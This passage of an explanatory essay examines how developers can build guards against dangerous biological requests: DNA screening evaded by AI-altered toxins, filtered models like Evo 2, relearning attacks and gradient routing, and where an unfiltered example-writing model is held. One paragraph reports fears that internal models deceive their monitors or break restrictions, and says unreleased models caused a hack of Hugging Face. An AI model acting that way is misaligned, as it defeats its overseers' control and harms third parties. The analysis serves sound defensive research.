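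Wittmann and colleagues also made the test easier by including an altered protein only if at least three of the four programs had flagged the whole sequence in the earlier study. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of cutting a sequence up, but it excludes the versions that had got past two or more programs. The results therefore provide little evidence about the most troublesome part of the original 3%.

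*Experimental evaluation of AI-driven protein design risks using safe biological proxies*, a laboratory study that used harmless proteins as stand-ins, provides the best evidence on whether altered proteins still work. According to Wittmann and colleagues, its results suggest that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to make a working protein that differs enough from the original to get past an updated screening program. They conclude that updated screening works against widely used design tools, but that it would stop working if a tool could design functional proteins that barely resemble natural ones. The developers of another screening system, described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, also expect advances in protein design to undermine screening gradually.

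### IBBIS and the restricted data

A collection of altered toxins that screening software misses can help people improve the software or get past it. Before publishing, Horvitz's team consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, who disagreed about how much to share. The Tech reports that Science rejected the first version of the paper because it was too vague for other scientists to reproduce.

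The solution was to publish the findings and restrict the data and code behind them. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, a nonprofit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds the restricted material. It sorts the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Researchers who want access give IBBIS their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a confidentiality clause.

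Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme indefinitely. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once the risk has fallen, and to hand the collection to another trusted organization if IBBIS can no longer look after it. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed tiered access to hazardous information. IBBIS also controls access to the data from the 2026 test on fragments.

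As a custodian, IBBIS has more control over access than the organizations that hand out WMDP's restricted papers, because those papers are already public. The altered sequences were new, so a company building its own screening program can't assemble the same test from published sources. It has to ask IBBIS or generate its own examples, which would create a second dangerous collection.

### Could a filtered biological model have made the tests?

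Some developers of biological models filter their training data, much as chatbot developers do. A well-known case is Evo 2, a model from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners that reads and writes DNA. According to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025), the developers excluded pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues specify in the technical paper, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, that they left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi.

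The exclusion had the intended effect, and Evo 2 predicted the DNA of these viruses poorly. Brixi and colleagues also found no correlation between its predictions and the measured effects of mutations on proteins from viruses that infect humans. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year* reports that the model produced only random DNA when users prompted it for such viruses. Filtering also weakens models that read proteins instead of DNA. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models lost more performance on viral proteins, while performance on other proteins barely changed.

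Evo 2 would therefore have been a poor source of test cases for the viral proteins in the Science study. A screening program is right to pass random DNA, so its makers would have learned nothing from the test. Random output is, however, easier to notice than the fluent errors of a filtered chatbot.

The answer is less clear for toxins. Ricin comes from the castor plant, so an exclusion that covers only viruses would not remove it. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, the filter for another model, ESM3-open, removed both viral sequences and select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates most strictly. Ricin is a select agent, so that filter may have removed it.

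The design tools in the Science study also started from a protein the researchers supplied. As with rewriting a paper, altering a supplied protein probably takes less specific knowledge than producing one from memory. A filtered design tool might have worked for some of the 72 proteins, though nobody seems to have tried. The researchers needed unfiltered tools to cover all of them, including the viral ones.

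### Why the method doesn't transfer to chat

DNA screening has an advantage over chat guards because a computer can calculate how similar two sequences are. Wittmann and colleagues plotted how often each screening program flagged a fragment against the fragment's similarity to the natural original, which shows roughly where each program starts to fail. Researchers can also predict a whole protein's shape by computer and use it to pick out the altered versions most likely to work, so they can sort tens of thousands of examples without an expert reading each one.

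Dangerous advice has no such measure. Two correct explanations of how to make Tessavane might have almost no sentences in common, and a useless explanation might differ from a correct one only in a temperature. Software that scores how similar texts are in topic and wording would rate the useless and correct versions as nearly identical. A developer could ask a model for 76,000 rewordings of a dangerous answer but could not use those scores to find the ones that were still dangerous. A person or model with knowledge of the subject would have to read them. Sharma and colleagues' comparison of a helpful-only model's answers to plain and disguised requests is probably the closest a chat developer can get to such a measure.

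The advantage is limited because the supplier wants to know whether a sequence is harmful, and similarity is only a proxy for that. A small change can disable a toxin, and a very different sequence might do the same harm.

### Screening for function instead of similarity

For this reason, *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes that suppliers screen for what a protein would do, starting with toxins, the easiest case. It argues that only a small part of all possible sequences can form working proteins, and that a model can learn the physical and chemical limits that determine which ones do. Wittmann and colleagues agree that such screening programs are needed but say that none is ready for use.

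A program of this kind would be much more like a chat guard. It would have to learn what makes a protein harmful, probably from labelled examples, and it might inherit gaps from the model it was built on. *ViroBench* (2026) offers some evidence of how serious those gaps would be. It compared how well biological models identify a virus's group and the kind of host it infects. The larger version of Evo 2 did about as well as models specialized in viruses, and sometimes better. Another model, trained without any viral sequences, also did well, perhaps because other organisms' genomes contain remnants of old viral infections.

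This resembles Rathi and Radford's finding that models trained without medical text could still recognize it. But sorting viruses into groups is different from judging which ones are dangerous, and Evo 2's training data did include viruses that infect bacteria. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) takes a more direct approach by probing Evo 2's internal activity for features relevant to biosecurity.

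Design tools could also mark their own output. *SynthID Bio* (Kohli, Stutz and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for watermarking synthetic biology, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* discusses how a watermark in AI-generated proteins could support DNA screening. Watermarking requires no dangerous examples, but it can identify only the output of tools that apply it, and someone planning harm would presumably choose a tool that doesn't.

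Edward You, who helped prepare the 2010 US guidance for DNA suppliers as an FBI agent, makes a different criticism in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026). He writes that the group preparing the guidance had to consider both what people were ordering and why. It developed lists of dangerous sequences for the first question but did much less about the second, because its members knew more about biology than about human behavior. Wittmann and colleagues also expect that short or heavily altered sequences may not contain enough information to identify a threat, and that suppliers will have to consider the customer and their other orders.

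## Who must hold the dangerous material

Someone must keep each source of examples described so far, and this raises an objection to hazard filtering itself. A developer that filters its generator but keeps an unfiltered model to train the guard still has the dangerous capability. It has only moved the capability from the product to an internal server, and it may have paid for a second model to do so.

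The reply is that one secured internal copy is a smaller risk than a capable model open to millions of users, and much smaller than weights that anyone can download. Some invented numbers show how far this reply goes. Suppose 100 people a year would misuse the recipe for Tessavane if they could get it. A developer offers an unfiltered model online behind a guard, and five of the 100 get past the guard. Each year there is also a 2% chance that a thief takes the weights and publishes them, which would give all 100 the recipe. The expected number of people who get it is

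0.98 · 5 + 0.02 · 100 = 6.9

Now the developer puts a filtered generator online and keeps the unfiltered model in-house. Nobody can get the recipe from the product, but the unfiltered model could still be stolen, so the expected number is 0.02 · 100 = 2. If the developer had planned to publish the weights, filtering would have cut the number from 100 to 2. The objection is therefore sound about theft, and it is stronger against a company that never releases weights than against a developer of open models.

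The developer can also make theft less likely. A model that only writes training examples can run on a few machines without an internet connection, while a product for millions of users has to run on many. If the developer deleted that model after a month, the expected number in this example would fall to about 0.2. But the examples would remain, and they may be worth stealing too, because a good training set already contains thousands of correct answers sorted by topic, while a thief who takes a model still has to ask it the right questions. Deleting the examples as well would be awkward for a developer that uses activation classifiers, because it has to retrain them for each new generator.

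### Whether an internal model is a safe one

The reply assumes that a company can control what it keeps inside, an assumption that was openly disputed in late 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates at the two companies, reports that many employees no longer believe their employers can safely release their strongest internal models. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for how it uses its own models. The spokesperson also pointed to a recent delay in pretraining that gave the company time to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its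 releases.

Much of this dispute concerns the sources' fear that very capable models will deceive the people who monitor them or break out of their restrictions, which better security against theft would not prevent. Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

A model that writes examples for a guard is a milder case. It needs to know chemistry or biology and to comply with requests, but it doesn't need to be the developer's strongest model, use tools or act by itself. Its main risks are probably theft and misuse by people who already have access. Constantin's report that Anthropic ran contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off suggests that carelessness is another risk.

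### Five arrangements

A developer whose generator was trained on filtered data has several ways to find a source that knows enough to write the examples. A thief could steal something different in each case, and could always steal the finished examples from whoever stores them.

| Arrangement | Extra cost | Custodian | What a thief gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | A second pretraining run | The developer | A complete, knowledgeable model |
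| Filtered model, later trained on the removed documents | Further training, probably far less than a second run | The developer | The retrained model, or a sorted collection of dangerous text |
| One training run with a detachable hazardous part | About 5% more computing in a small test | The developer | The complete model, or a small part that fits the public one |
| Older or open-weight model | Very little | The developer, or everyone who has downloaded the model | Little that is new |
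| Outside body | Delay and less control | An agency or nonprofit | Little from the developer, but possibly a great deal from the body |

Training a separate twin is the simplest arrangement and the most expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, call separately trained models the gold standard for giving different users different capabilities, but consider the cost prohibitive for frontier models. A twin used only to write examples could be smaller than the generator, which would save money, but it would also know less, leaving gaps in what the guard learns.

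### Teaching a filtered model afterwards

The developer could instead pretrain one filtered model and train a copy of it on the documents the filter removed, but filtered models are slow to learn what they missed. O'Brien and colleagues tested this as an attacker would, by training their filtered models on the restricted WMDP biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or two passes through the collection. The models showed substantial resistance throughout. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards added after pretraining had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

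The resistance that protects the public in this way also makes it harder for the developer to recreate a knowledgeable writer. But the attack was small compared with what a developer could do. It used 305 million tokens, and the models had read 550 billion in pretraining:

305 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.055%

Each run took about 17 hours on two processors. The developer also has far more text to train on. The blocklist removed 8.42% of documents from the 500-billion-token main phase of pretraining. If those documents were of average length, they contain about 42 billion tokens. If 11% of that text is hazard-related, as in the sample of flagged web pages that Llama judged, the developer has roughly 4.6 billion useful tokens, 15 times as many as the attack used.

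*Beyond Data Filtering* gives some idea of how many tokens relearning takes. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, trained 254-million-parameter models on Wikipedia, with biology as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Models trained without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model, or roughly two-thirds of the approximately 137 million that the filter had removed. The researchers mixed in an equal amount of other text, which brought the total to about 5% of the original training.

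If the same proportion held for the models in Deep Ignorance, the developer would need about 3 billion hazard-related tokens. Adding an equal amount of ordinary text would bring the total to only about 1% of the pretraining run. This is a very rough extrapolation from small models, and it is based on how well a model predicts text, not whether it can write correct instructions. Still, it suggests that the resistance is a much bigger obstacle for a lone attacker with a modest collection of papers than for the company that ran the filter.

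The evidence conflicts on whether adding knowledge after pretraining works as well as mixing it in from the start. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites studies in which adding it later was less effective. Roland and colleagues found little difference in models with 800 million parameters, although they gave each subject only about 40 million tokens. They also tried a version that needs less compute, in which the filtered model stays fixed and the new knowledge goes into an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. The adapters did about as well as full retraining with one subject at a time, but generally did worse when the researchers switched on several at once.

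A developer who only wants examples may not need to retrain a filtered model, since it can work from a document in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could connect such a model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users and disconnect it for everyone else. If a guard builder used the same connection to write examples, the database would be the only dangerous thing to lock up, and someone who stole the model would not get the database.

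The removed documents need protection in either case. O'Brien and colleagues withheld them out of caution, though they released their models and code. As with the WMDP papers, withholding the documents mainly hides which ones were selected, because other people can obtain the text collections they came from.

### A hazardous part that comes off

The third arrangement trains a single model on all the data but confines the dangerous knowledge to a part that the developer can remove. In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that each parameter needs to improve the prediction. Every text therefore changes almost every parameter a little, so knowledge of any one subject ends up spread across the network and nobody can cut it out cleanly.

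Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, so that text on a chosen subject alters mainly a chosen part of the network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, demonstrated it on children's stories. They wanted a small model that handled most stories well but did badly on any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, which was a fifth of the training data. They did this in three steps:

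1. **Expand.** They added new neurons, the network's basic computing units, to some of its layers.
2. **Route.** They trained the model from scratch on all the stories. At selected words in the forest stories, they held back learning in the original neurons of those layers, so the new ones did most of it.
3. **Ablate.** They deleted the new neurons, then trained the model very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

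Routing has an advantage over leaving out the forest stories when the labels are incomplete. With perfect labels, leaving them out would have been easier and worked at least as well. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed only the word "California" to one of the many numbers that a model passes between its layers. After training, the words most closely associated with that number also included "Oregon" and "Sacramento", though the researchers had routed neither. They call this absorption. Once part of the network has begun to specialize in a subject, related text tends to change that part too, even without a label.

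The version in *Beyond Data Filtering*, called Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a small part of every layer for the dangerous subject from the start. The treatment of each text depends on its label:

| Label | Reserved part while the model reads | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | On | Only the reserved part |
| Harmless | Off | Only the rest of the network |
| Uncertain | On | All of them |

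In symbols, where θ stands for parameters, η for the size of a training step and L for the prediction error, a dangerous text has this effect:

θ_reserved ← θ_reserved − η · ∇L
θ_rest ← θ_rest

Training on harmless text with the reserved part switched off prepares the model to work without that part. After training, the developer removes it by setting θ_reserved to zero. In the Wikipedia experiment, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads (the components that relate words to each other) and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. For any given level of general knowledge, the model without its reserved part had less biology knowledge than a model trained without biology articles, and even less than one trained without medicine, chemistry and environment articles as well. General learning was slower, by an amount equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the computing.

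A second experiment measured how much dangerous text leaks into the rest of the network when the labels miss it. The researchers trained models on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forbidden subject, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. That was 144 million tokens. After they removed the reserved part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens:

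leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the generator learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage also fell as the models grew, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

Guards trained on the documents a filter removed get no examples of the kinds of text the filter missed. A model with a reserved part is trained on that text too, and probably stores most of it in the reserved part. The complete model could therefore write examples of it for the guard, while the generator, which is the same model without that part, would retain little of it. Nobody seems to have tried this, but *Beyond Data Filtering* proposes keeping both versions, the complete one for trusted users such as medical researchers and the other for everyone else.

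Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects. They gave a model a separate module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that served as a stand-in for specialized code. They measured knowledge of a subject with a compute ratio:

compute ratio = training an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error / that model's full training

One run with four modules closely matched five separately filtered models, with a fifth of the training. A guard builder that needs only two models, a writer and a generator, would save at most half. When half the labels were missing, the modules removed considerably more than filtering did. The compute ratio on removed subjects, which is 1 for a model that has lost nothing, was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering. Much of what any small model learns from virology papers is ordinary English, which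 it can also learn from other text, so a ratio of 0.60 does not mean that 60% of the virology survived.

The largest model in these tests had 5 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues warn that a production version would take considerable engineering. They also don't know how well the separation lasts through post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. A guard builder would have to find out, because the writer must be trained to comply with requests and the generator to refuse some of them.

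In the 800-million-parameter model, each module had about 49 million parameters, and switching one back on restored the missing ability to its normal level. A company that serves its model online could store the modules separately from the copies that answer the public, so that someone who stole the deployed weights would get only the ignorant model. Losing a module would be much more dangerous for a company that publishes its weights, because the module is a small file that would work in the copies people had already downloaded.

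### Borrowed models and shared custodians

Using an older or open-weight model avoids most of these problems because its capabilities are already available elsewhere. Someone who steals a copy of a public model from the developer's servers gains nothing. The developer still has to protect the examples and any version of the model it has trained further on hazardous text.

The disadvantage is that open models lag behind closed ones, by six to twelve months according to O'Brien and colleagues in 2025. This gap may matter little for a guard against old hazards, since a recipe published decades ago is in older training data too. It would matter more for recently discovered dangerous methods. The arrangement also depends on some developers continuing to release unfiltered models.

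An outside body can hold the material for several developers at once, as IBBIS does for makers of DNA screening software. Suppose that ten developers each kept an unfiltered twin, and each twin had the invented 2% yearly risk of theft. The chance that a thief would get at least one of them in a year would be

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

A single shared collection with the same security would bring the risk back to 2%, though it would be a more attractive target. The body holding it might also have better security than a start-up could afford, and experts who can check whether an answer is correct.

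The drawback is that the guard's developer has to rely on the body that holds the dangerous material. If the body hands over examples, the developer becomes a custodian of them too. If it hands over only hints, as the NNSA did with its nuclear indicators, the developer may never learn what its guard misses. The body could instead train the guard itself and return the finished classifier, which would contain far less usable information than the examples. To do this, the body would need the developer's base model and enough computing power, and it would have to repeat the work whenever the guard needed an update.

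### The rules on holding it

For most hazardous text, a developer is constrained mainly by its own rules. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models in 2025 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Most such measures are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. Anthropic's framework ties the security of a model's weights to what the model can do. The company activated its level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make CBRN weapons. Under such a rule, an unfiltered twin should get at least as much protection as the product, since it has more hazardous knowledge. A rule that applied only to released models would not cover the twin.

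Nuclear weapons are different because US law can restrict even information that someone works out from public sources, as the case of the Princeton student's design showed. If an unfiltered model wrote a correct design for a guard's training set, the developer's staff might not be able to keep it lawfully. Most of the arrangements in the table are therefore legally risky for this subject, which is a reason to use an outside body with the right clearances.

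Biology has no such regime, but some experts want a tiered one. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a report from the research organization RAND that proposes nine measures against AI-assisted biological attacks. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that legitimate scientists should get the datasets most open to misuse through tiered access. The concern is mainly with open data and tools, including those from universities, because companies already restrict much of their own biological data. Tiered access would, however, slow scientific research.

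A company would have to qualify for the top tier before it could train a guard on the most dangerous data. But the tiers would also give guard builders expert labels that somebody else had paid for. Developers could filter the top tier out of pretraining and draw near-miss examples for the guard from the tier below it. The labels would have the same limits as labels on scientific papers, because they would describe datasets rather than conversations.

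Child sexual abuse material is the strictest case, because in the UK possessing it is a crime whatever the holder's intent, apart from a few narrow defences. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) explains that criminal liability prevented developers from testing whether their systems could produce it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, is one of the few organizations licensed to search for it online.

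In 2026 the UK tightened the law and created a way to permit testing. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply anything, including software, "made or adapted" for creating such images. The maximum sentence is five years. The defences cover the intelligence agencies, the communications regulator Ofcom, and people working to prevent or investigate crime. The official text lists the offence as not yet in force. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet describes a further "Technology Testing Defence", under which a minister can permit relevant organizations to possess an image generator of this kind for an appropriate purpose. Its example is testing what a model can do. It doesn't mention training a guard, which would mean holding examples for longer and for a purpose other than testing.

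The offence targets people who optimize models for this purpose, and the UK government says it will not criminalize AI developers. If lawmakers drew a similar line for weapons, an ordinary unfiltered twin might be permitted. A filtered model that its developer had deliberately retrained on hazardous documents would look much more like one "adapted" for the forbidden use, even if the developer used it only to write examples for a guard classifier. The developer would then need an exemption like the one for testing.

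The same factsheet describes how other people can use a forbidden collection without seeing it. The Home Office maintains a database of millions of files that police have found in investigations. Border officers can check a traveller's device against it in about 15 seconds, and they get an alert if the device contains known material but don't see the material itself. The scan finds only files already in the database, so it misses new images. This kind of matching would suit chat even less than it suits DNA orders.

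### Unfiltered models for registered specialists

Some researchers also propose that most people use the filtered model, while biologists or security researchers with a legitimate need register for one that kept the dangerous knowledge. Roland and colleagues designed their modules for this kind of access, so a virologist's account could have virology switched on and nuclear physics off. With four modules, one training run could produce 16 combinations.

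Companies already restrict access to some model abilities. Owens reports that Anthropic does not give general users access to protein design and other research-level biology in its most capable model. Mills describes a related idea, in which companies keep frontier models in-house and outsiders use them only through products for fields such as science and mathematics.

The main benefit for building the guard is that the specialists' fees would help pay for a model the developer needs anyway. If the specialists let the developer use their conversations, these would also supply the expert questions that synthetic data tends to lack. The guard's job would change in front of the specialists' model, because that model knows the subject and a mistake by the guard could release a correct answer. Anthropic designed its classifiers for that situation, and the same examples could train a guard for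 each model.

The proposal also weakens the reply to the relocation objection, because the dangerous model is no longer a single locked copy with a handful of users. A thief could steal the password to any registered account, and a specialist with bad intentions could misuse their own. Registration would do little to stop such a specialist, since some of the researchers in Anthropic's five biology cases might well have passed a credential check. A developer could limit the damage by giving each specialist access only to the subject they need, but dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that where the overlap is large, it may be impossible to separate the two, and a vaccine researcher's module would then contain much of what a guard is supposed to keep from everyone else.
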